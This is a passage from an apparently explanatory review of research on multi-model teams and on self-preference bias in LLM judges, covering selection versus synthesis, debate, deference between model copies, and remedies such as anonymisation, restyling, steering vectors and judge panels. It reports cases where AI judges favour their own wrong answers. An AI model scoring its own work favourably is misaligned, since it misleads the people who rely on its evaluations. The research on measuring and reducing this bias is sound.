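Maryanskyy and colleagues then compared selection with synthesis on 42 open-ended tasks, including code review, fiction and medical ethics. Each team produced three candidates. In some conditions, a panel of Claude Sonnet, GPT-5-mini and a DeepSeek-V3 model chose the final answer. The same three judges then compared every team's final answer with a single answer by Claude Opus. A win rate of 0.5 means the team did as well as Opus alone.

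| Team | How it reached one answer | Win rate, original judges | Win rate, outside judges |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Panel selects | 0.810 | 0.611 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Members vote | 0.496 | 0.506 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet synthesises | 0.179 | 0.312 |
| Three answers from Opus | Panel selects | 0.512 | 0.500 |
| Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku | Panel selects | 0.929 | 0.726 |

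With the original judges, selection beat synthesis on all 42 tasks. But the same judges had picked the selected answers, which favours selection even if it doesn't improve quality. Suppose the three candidates and the Opus answer are equally good, and a judge with consistent taste picks its favourite of the three, then compares it with the Opus answer. The judge's favourite of all four is equally likely to be any of them, so the selected answer wins 75% of the time despite being no better. The reported 0.810 is only a little higher.

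Maryanskyy and colleagues reply that the three-Opus team went through the same process and scored only 0.512. But the judges could barely tell the Opus answers apart, so they had little chance to apply their own preferences. When outside judges compared that team's selected answers with the single Opus answer, every verdict was a tie.

Two outside judges, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GLM-5, had taken no part in the selection. In their verdicts, selection led Opus by 11 points instead of 31, and synthesis trailed by 19 instead of 32. A third outside judge, GPT-4o-mini, declared a tie in 99.6% of its comparisons. Including it gives 0.500 for selection and 0.119 for synthesis, but these values are hard to interpret because the same calculation gives the three-Opus team 0.000 even though all its verdicts were ties. Gemini 2.0 Flash is also from the same family as one of the team's members, so family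 preference could account for some of selection's remaining lead.

In the synthesis test, Claude Sonnet, a weaker model than Opus, wrote every merged answer, so the comparison with Opus is partly a comparison of the two models. The experiment had no condition in which Sonnet answered alone or Opus did the merging. Either would have helped show how much of the deficit came from synthesis.

Sonnet was also one of the original judges, so it scored its own merged answers. It gave them a win rate of 0.234, between GPT-5-mini's 0.131 and DeepSeek's 0.345. This shows no obvious self-preference, but the rival answer came from Opus, which is in the same model family, and a preference for Opus could have hidden Sonnet's preference for its own answers.

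Self-preference may have had more effect on the vote, where each model chose the best answer from a pool that included its own. If all three voted for their own answers, the system broke the tie at random. That would waste the team's diversity, but so would unbiased votes from models that judge answers poorly. The win rates don't show which of these happened, but a count of how often each model chose its own answer would.

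Replacing GPT-5.4 with the weaker Claude Haiku improved the result with both sets of judges. Maryanskyy and colleagues suggest that a weak answer makes the best one easier to spot. The cause is uncertain, because they hadn't planned this comparison and the improvement may have come from removing GPT-5.4 rather than from adding Haiku.

Maryanskyy and colleagues offer their model as a hypothesis about the dispute over Mixture-of-Agents because, they say, neither earlier study varied how the team reached one answer. But Wang and colleagues did vary it. They had Qwen1.5-110B-Chat either merge six answers or choose one, and merging did clearly better. The losing method was at a disadvantage in both studies. Selection lost in Wang and colleagues' study, where one model had to rank six answers, including its own, in a single call. Maryanskyy and colleagues found that synthesis did worse, but they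 used one weaker model for it and three judges comparing the answers in pairs for selection. Neither result shows that one method is better in general, and *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* reports that selection can be as successful as synthesis.

A system can also combine the two. *Agreement Before Diversity* (2026) proposes protecting the current answer on some questions and allowing synthesis on the rest. A varied set of answers may have the potential to improve on the current one, but that alone doesn't justify replacing it, because a fluent synthesiser can overwrite a correct answer as easily as it can repair a wrong one. The method does better than always synthesising only if the protected answers are more accurate than the synthesised ones would have been, and its gain can't exceed the share of questions it protects.

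### When models read each other's work

The proposers in these comparisons mostly worked independently. In a debate, models read one another's answers before they answer again, so the team can lose its variety before its answers are selected or merged.

*The Interaction Tax* (Ann, Liu and Tan, 2026) tested this with Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 11 optimisation tasks, such as finding a short route through 100 cities. A program scored every solution, so no judge's taste affected the results. The table shows how much each form of teamwork raised or lowered the score compared with the same models working independently. Scores range from 0 to 1, and the results are averaged over eight tasks.

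| Form of teamwork | Copies of one model | Different models |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chain, in which each model revises the last solution | +0.051 | −0.024 |
| Solver, reviewer and refiner | +0.044 | −0.035 |
| Debate | +0.012 | −0.078 |
| Independent proposals, then synthesis | +0.012 | +0.016 |

Ann and colleagues call the loss in mixed teams an "interaction tax". Different models start with different solutions and lose that advantage when they converge, whereas copies of one model have less variety to lose. However, a mixed team's independent solutions also set a higher baseline, which leaves less room for any form of teamwork to improve on them.

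Much of the pattern comes from one task, the Erdős overlap problem, which asks for a function that overlaps as little as possible with shifted copies of itself. With a solver, reviewer and refiner, teams of copies of one model gained 0.33 on this task, while teams of different models lost 0.28. Excluding the task brings both averages close to zero and shrinks the chain's gap from 0.075 to about 0.01. Even then, debate hurts mixed teams more than same-model teams, largely because of a different task.

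The benefit of diversity also depends on the Erdős problem. In a separate experiment with three tasks and 120 runs, Ann and colleagues compared same-model teams with mixed teams, and synthesising the proposals with choosing the highest-scoring one. Mixing models raised the score by 0.188 (95% interval 0.073 to 0.299), while synthesising instead of choosing made almost no difference. Without the Erdős problem, the benefit of mixing was 0.014 (interval −0.109 to 0.139).

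GPT-4o answered that problem with the same constant function every time, and it scored higher than what the other two models usually found. In another part of the study, GPT-4o alone averaged 0.710, compared with 0.568 for the mixed team when the system chose the team's best proposal. The team benefited more from including GPT-4o than from combining different ideas.

### Whether the solutions converge

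Ann and colleagues write that the average distance between the agents' solutions fell from 0.315 before interaction to 0.229 afterwards. But in their table, both figures are for Mixture-of-Agents, the first without synthesis and the second with it. Its proposers never read each other's solutions, so the drop reflects merging. The distance is 0.312 for debate, in which the models do respond to each other. It is also 0.312 for repeated samples from one model, so by this measure the mixed team was hardly more varied than a single model to begin with.

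Scores from individual rounds are better evidence that the benefit of diversity is lost during debate. On Difference Bases, a task about sets of numbers where lower scores are better, the mixed debate improved from 889 to 72 by the second round, then worsened to 274 in the third. The same-model debate improved throughout, from 436 to 132 to 66. On the Erdős problem, the mixed debate also got slightly worse in the third round, from 0.30 to 0.38, but still finished ahead of the same-model debate, which scored 0.62.

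Ann and colleagues say the drop came when the agents read each other's full solutions. But the appendix describes a debate as an exchange of critiques followed by a merge, so the merge could also have caused the drop.

The synthesiser seldom combined ideas. On five of seven tasks, it copied the best proposal in at least 80% of runs. On circle packing, it improved on the best proposal in 60% of runs, and on Difference Bases, it did worse than the best proposal in half. Copying was often sensible, because the prompt gave the synthesiser every proposal's score. The selection model's s was close to 1 on the tasks where the synthesiser copied the best proposal, and self-preference could have little effect because the scores were visible.

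Ann and colleagues also tried each of the three models as synthesiser. The benefit of diversity was similar each time, between 0.170 and 0.234. They measured the final score, not which model's proposal survived, so the experiment doesn't show whether a synthesiser favours its own proposal.

Feedback from different models helped when a fault was easy to find. In a knapsack problem, where the chosen items must stay under a weight limit, all ten mixed debates ended with a valid solution, compared with two of ten same-model debates. In another task, the solution couldn't contain any three evenly spaced numbers, and violations were hard to spot because there were so many combinations to check. None of the ten mixed debates produced a valid solution, compared with six of ten same-model debates. Ann and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to open-ended writing, where no program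 can identify the best proposal.

### Deference to other models

If self-preference were the main reason that debates fail, models should cling to their own answers. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, found that they more often give way. Five copies of one model answered a question, and each then saw its own answer and one other copy's before answering again. When the two answers differed, the researchers measured:

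- conformity = how often the model switched to the other copy's answer
- obstinacy = how often it repeated its own

Conformity was higher in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. Both exceptions involved Mistral 7B. Choi and colleagues explain the gap by treating each answer as evidence that a model adds to its existing beliefs:

conformity − obstinacy = [(belief in the other answer − belief in its own) + (weight given to the other − weight given to itself)] ÷ total belief

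Here, total belief is the sum over all possible answers after the update. Copies of one model should have the same beliefs on average, so the first difference should cancel out. Any remaining gap would come from the weights, which are how the model treats an answer because of who gave it. To test this, the researchers removed the labels that identified the model's own answer and the other copy's. The table shows some of the results.

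| Model and task | Conformity with labels | Obstinacy with labels | Gap with labels | Gap without labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-32B, medical questions | 0.800 | 0.192 | 0.608 | 0.024 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, sentence completion | 0.747 | 0.240 | 0.507 | −0.032 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical questions | 0.618 | 0.382 | 0.236 | 0.036 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, medical questions | 0.543 | 0.392 | 0.151 | −0.157 |
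| Mistral 7B, school maths | 0.233 | 0.535 | −0.302 | −0.157 |

Removing the labels nearly eliminated the gap for the two Qwen models and GPT-OSS in these examples. Llama switched from favouring the other copy's answer to favouring its own by a similar amount. Mistral's preference for its own answers roughly halved.

For Qwen2.5-32B on the medical questions, anonymity reduced harmful changes more than helpful ones. Wrong answers from another copy displaced correct ones 64.3% less often, while correct answers displaced wrong ones 14.9% less often. Across the four benchmarks, accuracy stayed about the same in the three models the researchers checked. Choi and colleagues didn't expect a consistent improvement because, in their mathematical model, hiding the labels removes a distortion but gives the agents no new evidence about which answer is right.

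The labels may not explain the whole change, because the anonymous prompt also differed in other ways. The standard prompt always put the model's own answer first and the other copy's second, while the anonymous one shuffled them. A model biased towards whichever answer comes last would look deferential only in the standard version. The standard prompt also presented the other copy's answer to the model as one of the "other agents' opinions" and instructed it to consider those opinions and update its response. Some of the deference may be compliance with that instruction.

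The study didn't test a mixed team either. A further experiment gave the agents different roles, such as doctor or mathematician, but they were still copies of one model. The effect of the labels was smaller, falling from 0.584 to 0.390 for Qwen2.5-32B. Because the copies write alike, another copy's answer should be about as familiar to a model as its own, so the study shows little about preference for a familiar style. It does show that an "own" label doesn't always help the labelled text, although the same kind of label raised a judge's scores in the experiment by Chae and colleagues.

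### Losing variety without self-preference

Self-preference can reduce variety when one model chooses or merges the whole team's answers, because that model keeps its own answers or wording too often. In a debate, self-preference can instead preserve variety. If every model keeps its own answer, the team stays as varied as it began.

Deference can make a team converge, depending on the order the models answer in. Suppose two models disagree and behave as Qwen2.5-32B did on the medical questions. If the second model reads the first one's answer before replying, it adopts that answer 80% of the time with labels and about 51% of the time without them. Labels therefore make agreement much more likely, whether or not the first answer was right.

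If both models reply at the same time, they may swap answers. They agree only when one switches to the other's answer and the other keeps its own. If they decide independently, this happens in 2 × 0.80 × 0.192 = 31% of cases with labels and in about 50% without them. Hiding the labels would preserve variety when models take turns but could reduce it when they reply together.

A fair selector can also make a system's output uniform. On the Erdős problem, GPT-4o's constant function was usually the best proposal, so a system that chose by score would usually return it, whichever model made the choice. Variety among the proposals still helped by giving the selector more to choose from, and the uniform output did not reduce quality. For a poem or a list of ideas, uniform output could matter, because users may want different answers each time they ask.

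A model that merges other models' answers can lose their variety even if it wrote no draft of its own, as Grok did in a study by Wu and colleagues.

A uniform result is therefore not evidence of self-preference by itself, and the remedy depends on the cause. Removing names or evening out the candidate answers' style might reduce favouritism, but neither restores an idea that a model abandoned after reading another model's answer. To keep such ideas, the system has to collect the answers before the models see each other's work. If the problem is poor selection, the system needs a better judge, or several judges that don't make the same mistakes.

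## Reducing the bias by changing the text, the instructions or the judge

Developers can try to reduce self-preference by editing the answers before the judge reads them, changing the judge's instructions, or altering the judge itself. The usual sign of success is that the judge votes less often for its own bad answers. But that can also happen if the remedy makes the judge better at spotting bad answers in general, without changing its favouritism.

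The matched control can distinguish these. The judge in the earlier example voted for its own inferior answers 50% of the time and for other models' inferior answers 45% of the time, an excess of 5 points. Suppose that after a remedy, it votes for its own inferior answers only 40% of the time. Whether the favouritism has gone depends on how often it now votes for other models' inferior answers.

| Votes for others' inferior answers after the remedy | Excess for its own | Interpretation |
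|---:|---:|---|
| 35% | 5 points | Better judge, same favouritism |
| 40% | 0 points | No favouritism left |
| 45% | −5 points | Overcorrection |

Roytburg and colleagues made this comparison for judges that reason before giving a verdict. The original experiments on the other remedies did not include it, though some had weaker controls.

### Removing names and labels

The easiest remedy is to remove model names, and labels such as "your answer", from the prompt. This addresses judges' response to labels, which Chae and colleagues found. Their experiment changed only the label, so the result needs no matched control. Removing names and labels can't remove the bias that judges show without them, since the answers keep their style, wording and content.

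Authorship labels may matter less on a verdict than on an answer. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 check earlier verdicts for bias and then judge again. They presented each earlier verdict either as the model's own or as another model's. Across seven tests of 500 comparisons each, the results differed between the two labels by at most 0.8 percentage points.

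### Replacing two words

In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) replaced two words in an answer with synonyms to disguise which model wrote it. Each judge first answered multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles, giving an option and a short reason. A separate model, Llama 3.3 70B, then picked two words in the judge's reason and suggested the synonyms. Finally, the judge chose between its own edited answer and another model's unedited one.

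The table shows four of the nine judges, on questions where the judge was wrong and its rival was right. It leaves out verdicts that changed with the order of the answers. The recognition figures cover a wider set of questions.

| Judge | Votes for own wrong answer, before | After | Recognises own answer, before | After |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 73.2% | 66.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
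| Kimi-K2 | 71.2% | 67.8% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 71.7% | 68.6% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 39.4% | 36.1% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

Harmful self-preference fell by 3 to 7 points, but three of the judges still chose their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time.

Mahbub and Feng attribute the drop to weaker self-recognition. To check that the edits had not made the answers worse, they had 30 annotators make 2,500 comparisons of original and edited versions. The annotators found no difference in quality. Editing a judge's own answer also changed its preferences more than editing another model's answer did.

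The table fits this explanation poorly. Mistral-Small had the largest drop in harmful self-preference, although it rarely recognised its own answers even before the edit. The outside judges aren't a matched control either. A judge reading its own wrong answer has already answered the question wrongly, while an outside judge may know the right answer and be harder to sway with a small edit.

The synonyms may simply push votes away from the edited answer, whether it is right or wrong. This would help a weak judge, whose answers are often wrong, and hurt a strong one. Overall accuracy rose by 5.4 points for Llama 3.1 8B, the largest gain of the nine judges, and fell by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3, whose answers should have won 66% of its comparisons. When Roytburg and colleagues applied the matched control to the same reading test, Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own wrong answers 7.6 points less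 often than for other models' wrong answers. By that measure, it showed no favouritism, so its gain in accuracy must have another cause.

The method also requires identifying which answer the judge wrote and editing only that one. Mahbub and Feng didn't test replacing words with synonyms in both answers.

### Paraphrasing and restyling

Rewriting a whole answer can increase self-preference, even if replacing two words with synonyms reduces it. Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. Self-recognition and harmful self-preference both rose. They suggest that once the style was the same, the judge chose the answer it agreed with. A rewrite that preserves an answer's meaning cannot remove that cause. The paraphrase may also have weakened the rival's argument, since the judge was restating a conclusion it had rejected.

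In a further test, the judge wrote the explanation for its rival's correct option, and the rival wrote the explanation for the judge's wrong option. The three strongest of the original five judges then chose the correct option more often. This could be because they prefer their own writing even when it contradicts their own answer, or because they wrote more convincing explanations than their rivals.

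Restyling worked better for code. An outside model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, rewrote programs in a different coding style, and the researchers discarded any rewrite that gave different results on the test cases. Llama 3.3 70B got better at rejecting its own wrong programs when compared with those of five of six rivals, and Llama 3.1 70B with those of three of six, while neither got worse against the rest.

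Weaker recognition doesn't explain all of this improvement. Against GPT-3.5, Llama 3.3's accuracy rose from 22.7% to 54.5%, while its recognition of its own programs barely changed, from 13.6% to 14.3%. The samples were very small, and some of the percentages are consistent with as few as six programs.

### Putting every candidate in one style

Rewriting all the candidates removes the need to know which one the judge wrote. When Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite them, their measure of self-preference fell but never reached zero. *Bias Control and Injection for Multi-Agent Aggregation* (Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a shared plain style also helps models choose the right answer.

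The experiment tested every possible team of three from four small reasoning models on 220 competition maths problems. Each model wrote up to three solutions per problem. The system grouped the solutions by final answer and kept one from each group, so that no answer gained from being more common. Qwen3-8B then rewrote each remaining solution as plain prose, and the team's members chose among the rewritten versions. The table shows how often each member chose correctly before and after the rewriting. It leaves out problems on which the three models already agreed.

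| Team | Qwen | Phi | GLM | Nemotron |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen, Phi, GLM | 60.8% → 60.8% | 65.0% → 70.7% | 62.4% → 63.8% | – |
| Qwen, Phi, Nemotron | 62.1% → 63.9% | 68.2% → 70.6% | – | 57.8% → 58.1% |
| Qwen, GLM, Nemotron | 55.7% → 54.8% | – | 54.2% → 59.4% | 50.4% → 51.9% |
| Phi, GLM, Nemotron | – | 65.2% → 64.2% | 65.1% → 67.9% | 63.7% → 60.9% |

Accuracy held or rose in nine of the 12 settings, with an average gain of about 1.4 points. Lee and colleagues didn't measure whether the models favoured their own solutions and used no matched control, so the gain may have come from plain prose being easier to check, whoever wrote the original.

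The rewritten solutions also kept many clues to which model had written them. A classifier that saw only formatting features could identify which of three models had written a solution 94.1% of the time before the rewrite and 72.2% afterwards. When the classifier used a judge model's internal representation of the text instead, its accuracy fell only from 100% to 97.2%. Guessing would be right about a third of the time.

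A rewriter can also leave its own style on every answer. Qwen3-8B did the rewriting and was a member of three of the four teams, so its rewrites could have made all the candidates more familiar to one of the judges. There is no clear sign that this helped Qwen, whose accuracy rose by only 0.3 points on average, compared with 3.1 for GLM. When GLM or Nemotron did the rewriting instead, a team's final accuracy changed by between −2.4 and +1.3 points. Lee and colleagues consider this comparable performance, but the changes are about as large as the benefit of rewriting itself, which was 2.1 points on problems the models hadn't already agreed on.

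The rewriter may also remove real differences in quality. This risk is lower in maths, because a solution's value lies mostly in its calculations and final answer. The researchers told the rewriter to preserve the reasoning, equations and length, and the system checked the length and final answer. In one published example, the rewriter kept a wrong solution's errors but changed "We will show" to "We aim to demonstrate", which sounds less certain.

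Rewriting answers before a judge compares them can change their structure, tone and degree of certainty. This hardly matters in a maths problem, but in medical advice, clear structure, suitable tone and the right degree of certainty are part of the quality. A rewriter could make a confusing answer clearer and a well-written one duller, leaving the judge to compare texts that no user will read. A system could reduce this risk by using the rewritten versions to judge facts and reasoning, and the originals to judge clarity and tone.

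### Retesting a choice

If the judges still disagree after the rewriting, Lee and colleagues test how easily each judge changes its choice. They show it one solution with its chosen answer and two different solutions with the strongest rival answer. The imbalance favours switching, but a choice based on sound reasoning should be more likely to survive. The table compares this test with simpler ways of asking again.

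| Second test | Wrong choices changed | Right choices changed | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Same prompt again | 44.2% | 11.7% | 32.5 points |
| Order reversed | 48.3% | 14.0% | 34.3 points |
| Rival repeated as an exact copy | 56.2% | 18.9% | 37.3 points |
| Rival shown in two different solutions | 59.8% | 19.1% | 40.7 points |

Showing the judge the rival twice best separates wrong choices from right ones, but giving it the same prompt again produces most of that separation.

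These figures cover all the problems on which the models initially disagreed, but the method retests only those on which the judges still disagree after the rewriting. For those harder problems, the paper's other results imply that showing the rival twice changed about 71% of wrong choices and 42% of right ones, while reversing the order changed about 57% and 27%. The gap between wrong and right choices is therefore about 30 percentage points for both retests. Showing the rival twice still gave the best final accuracy on these problems, at 41.6%, compared with 39.3% for reversing the order and 37.6% without a retest.

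With both steps, the teams solved 74–78% of all the problems, 3 to 6 points more than the best alternative that didn't require knowing the strongest model in advance. They also used fewer tokens. But the retest detects choices that a judge is unsure about, so it would miss a judge that confidently prefers its own wrong answer.

### Judging one quality at a time

When a judge gives a single overall verdict, a familiar style can affect the whole judgement. Yang and colleagues instead had judges choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that won at least three of the five comparisons won overall. This method only requires changing the prompt, but each verdict takes more computation.

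The researchers tested the method on four judges that strongly favoured their own answers when comparing answers of equal quality. The bias fell by 31.5% on average, but much of that came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%, from 30.7 percentage points to about 9. The average reduction for the other three, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two Gemma 3 models, was only about 10% or 19%, depending on how the researchers calculated the 31.5% average. They report that the judges could still recognise clearly better answers about as well as before.

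Counting votes across the five qualities doesn't reduce bias by itself. If a judge favoured its own answer 60% of the time on each quality, and the five choices were independent, that answer would win a majority 68% of the time. Any improvement has to come from the separate questions, which may draw the judge's attention to faults it would otherwise miss.

Less consistent verdicts could also explain part of the drop. Yang and colleagues count only votes that stay the same in both orders. If the new prompt made half of LongCat's consistent verdicts depend on order, its rate of votes for itself would fall from 74% to about 37%, and its baseline from 43% to about 22%. The measured bias would halve, even though the remaining consistent verdicts were as lopsided as before.

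The baseline makes this test closer to a matched control than most tests of remedies. But it compares answers of equal quality, not equally bad ones, and it doesn't correct for a judge's general style preferences. The reported results cover only judges that favour themselves, so they don't show whether the method would help a judge such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which marked its own answers down.

### Warning the judge

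Yin and colleagues tested warnings against seven other biases. One was authority bias, in which a judge prefers a wrong answer because it cites invented experts or studies. A warning raised Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on this test from 78.8% to 90.6%, and Gemma 4 26B's from 51.0% to 74.8%.

They also had judges critique their own verdicts for a particular bias and then decide again. This improved results in 20 of 21 combinations of judge and bias, but it was less effective than a warning at reducing authority bias. Of the 106 comparisons that Claude first got wrong on the authority bias test, the critique corrected 28 and the warning corrected 62. Claude often noticed that a citation was invented but still concluded that its verdict was unbiased.

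These results may not carry over to self-preference. A judge warned about invented citations can look for them, but it would have to recognise its own writing before discounting it.

A warning did fail in *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), where Llama 3.1 8B compared its own one-sentence news summaries with GPT-3.5's. The prompt explained that evaluators tend to prefer their own outputs and told the judge to choose its own only if it was objectively better. According to the paper, this corrected none of the cases where the judge had wrongly preferred its own summary. The judge was much smaller than those in the study by Yin and colleagues, which may also have contributed to the failure.

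### Reasoning before the verdict

A judge that reasons may find a mistake in its own answer, or it may repeat the mistake. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues found that reasoning reduced harmful self-preference, but the later test with a matched control gave mixed results. Yang and colleagues tried reasoning on the four judges from their five-part comparison and found that it sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

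Models trained to reason at length aren't reliably fairer either. Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues compared three judges built on Qwen2.5-32B, each choosing between its own answers and those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The standard instruction-trained version gave itself a win rate 2.6 points higher than the reference panel did. The gap was 4.8 points for a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 0.6 points for QwQ-32B, another reasoning model. QwQ's small gap is hard to interpret because the panel gave it a win rate of 92.4%, which left little room for it to overrate itself. None of these comparisons used a matched control.

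### How a steering vector works

Steering changes a model's behaviour while it runs, without retraining it. As a model reads, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations. One way to build and use it is as follows:

1. Collect examples in which the judge gave a fair verdict and examples in which it wrongly favoured itself.
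2. Record the activations at one layer for both groups and calculate the average for each.
3. Subtract the biased average from the fair average. The difference is the steering vector, v.
4. When the judge makes a new decision, add a multiple of v to its activations h at that layer:

h′ = h + αv

The multiplier α sets the strength of the steering. Suppose a toy model has two numbers per token, and the fair average is (2, 1) while the biased average is (1, 3). The steering vector is the fair average minus the biased average, or (1, −2). With α = 0.5, steering moves an activation of (1, 3) to (1.5, 2), halfway to the fair average.

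Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, used this approach to control what a model said about authorship. They built the vector from 290 pairs of texts, one by the model and one by a person, whose authors the model had identified correctly. They then subtracted from it components linked to simple output words such as "Yes" and "My".

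Adding the vector around the middle of the network made the model claim any text as its own, and subtracting it made the model deny authorship. At the best settings, this worked every time. In one example, the steered model claimed to have written a news report about election lawsuits. Adding the vector only to a text's tokens, and not where the model answered, also made the model more likely to claim that text. At the main layer, adding the vector had no effect on an unrelated yes-or-no task, and subtracting it strongly had a modest effect.

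This shows that researchers can control a model's claims about authorship, but Ackerman and Panickssery didn't test whether the vector changes which text the model prefers.

### Steering self-preference

Barzdukas and colleagues built vectors for preference itself, using the comparison between Llama and GPT-3.5 summaries. A panel of three other models supplied the reference labels. The researchers built some vectors by averaging, as described above, and others by repeatedly adjusting a vector to make the desired verdict more likely and the biased one less likely. They tried both methods with and without labels showing which summary was the judge's.

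The table shows how many of the judge's original votes each method changed. A good remedy would have a high figure in the first column and low figures in the other two. The fine-tuned judge is included for comparison.

| Method | Undeserved votes for itself | Deserved votes for itself | Correct votes for the rival |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Averaged vector, with labels | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Averaged vector, no labels | 97% | 87% | 23% |
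| Optimised vector, with labels | 23% | 78% | 83% |
| Optimised vector, no labels | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% |

In the headline result, steering corrected 97% of the undeserved votes, but a rule that always picked the rival's summary would correct all of them. That rule would also reverse every deserved vote for the judge's own summary, and the averaged vectors reverse nearly all of those votes. The optimised vector without labels reversed about half of the correct votes in both groups, as a coin flip would.

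In the paper's human validation, people agreed with the panel on 80.2% of 283 verdicts overall, and the rates for the three groups imply that between 11% and 22% of all votes were undeserved. If the table's rates apply to the same mix, the optimised vector without labels would correct at most 21 of every 100 verdicts and spoil at least 39.

The target is also doubtful, because people agreed with the panel only 43.8% of the time on the votes it called undeserved. They sided with the judge more often than not, so reversing those votes would have moved the judge away from human opinion. The prompt with labels also told the judge to consider its own writing preferences, which invites self-preference.

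The experiment had no matched control. Five of its six researchers later worked on the study that introduced one. In that study, Roytburg and colleagues argue that developers need controlled measurements to choose the right steering targets.

### Fine-tuning the judge

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so it needs training data and access to the model. Barzdukas and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to make a chosen response more likely than a rejected one. The chosen response was the panel's verdict and the rejected one was the opposite verdict.

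This gave the best balance in the table, but it may have done little for overall accuracy. Assuming the same estimated mix of verdicts, it would correct 5 to 11 of every 100 verdicts and make 6 to 10 correct ones wrong. The paper describes training on all the examples in the three groups, so the judge may have been trained on some of the test verdicts. A judge trained this way also learns the panel's tastes along with its standards. Again, there was no matched control.

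Another option is to leave the judge unchanged and train a second model to check its verdicts. Yin and colleagues tested RBD-8B, a bias detector built by another team. It reads a verdict and, if it finds bias, explains the problem so that the judge can reconsider. It was trained on four biases, none of them self-preference. On three biases it was not trained on, it made results worse in five of nine cases.

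The detector also did badly on position bias, even though its training covered it. When they used the detector, all three judges became less consistent when the answers changed places, and Gemma 4's consistency fell from 83.7% to 60.4%. Yet the detector helped all three judges with authority bias, which its training had not covered. A detector for self-preference would need its own tests and reliable training examples of undeserved votes. The disagreement between people and the panel in *Breaking the Mirror* suggests that such examples are hard to collect.

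## Panels of judges and statistical corrections

A developer who can't remove a judge's bias can reduce its effect by combining several judges' verdicts. If one of three judges adds 6 points to the score of its own answer and the other two add nothing, the average rises by only 2 points. But averaging doesn't reduce an error that all the judges share.

### The original case for panels

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposed using a panel of three smaller models from different developers (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5) in place of GPT-4, then the usual judge. The researchers used Cohen's κ to measure each judge's agreement with human annotators on three sets of factual questions, and compared each judge's ranking of models with the ranking from human votes on Chatbot Arena.

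| Measure | GPT-4 | Best single panel member | Panel |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Natural Questions, κ | 0.627 | 0.749 | 0.763 |
| TriviaQA, κ | 0.841 | 0.902 | 0.906 |
| HotpotQA, κ | 0.830 | 0.873 | 0.867 |
| Chatbot Arena, correlation | 0.817 | 0.883 | 0.917 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all four measures and cost seven to eight times less. However, most of its members also beat GPT-4 on their own, and on the factual questions the panel was hardly better than its best member. GPT-4 did worse partly because of its prompt. An instruction not to "overthink" raised its κ on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725.

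The panel's scores also deviated less from human scores. Its errors across models had a standard deviation of 2.2, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5, the most variable judge. On one set of multi-step questions, each judge overrated its own answers more than any other judge overrated them. A panel can dilute this kind of individual bias.

Later panels can appear more or less successful depending on what they are compared with. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that panels of three different models had 37.0% less bias than the average single judge when rating sentiment, and 34.6% less when rating toxicity. Two judges were enough for an improvement, and more than three added little.

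Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, compared a panel of nine judges from seven model families with its best member. The judges did three language-inference tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and chose between answers in a preference benchmark. The panel matched its best member on one task (72.0% against 71.8%) and was 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points less accurate on the other three. On the task where it matched, removing any one of six of the nine judges would have improved its accuracy.

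But a developer needs labelled examples to find out which judge is best. Without them, a panel offers some protection against picking a bad one.

### Counting independent votes

Suppose a panel has n judges, and r is the average correlation between two judges' errors. The panel's average verdict is then about as precise as that of this many independent judges:

effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

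The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each vote has variance v, the average of n independent votes has variance v/n. A correlation of r between votes multiplies that variance by 1 + (n − 1)r, so n correlated votes are as precise as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. Five judges with r = 0.5 count as 5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7, independent judges. Adding judges can't raise this number above 1/r, which is 2 in this example.

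Researchers measure r by recording a 1 when a judge disagrees with the reference label and a 0 otherwise, then correlating these records across questions. The table shows results from Kohli and from *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, whose ten judges were five small open-weight models, each run with two prompts.

| Panel | Judges | r | Effective votes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Kohli, language inference | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
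| Kohli, preference benchmark | 9 | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, small judges | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, six leading models and five small ones | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

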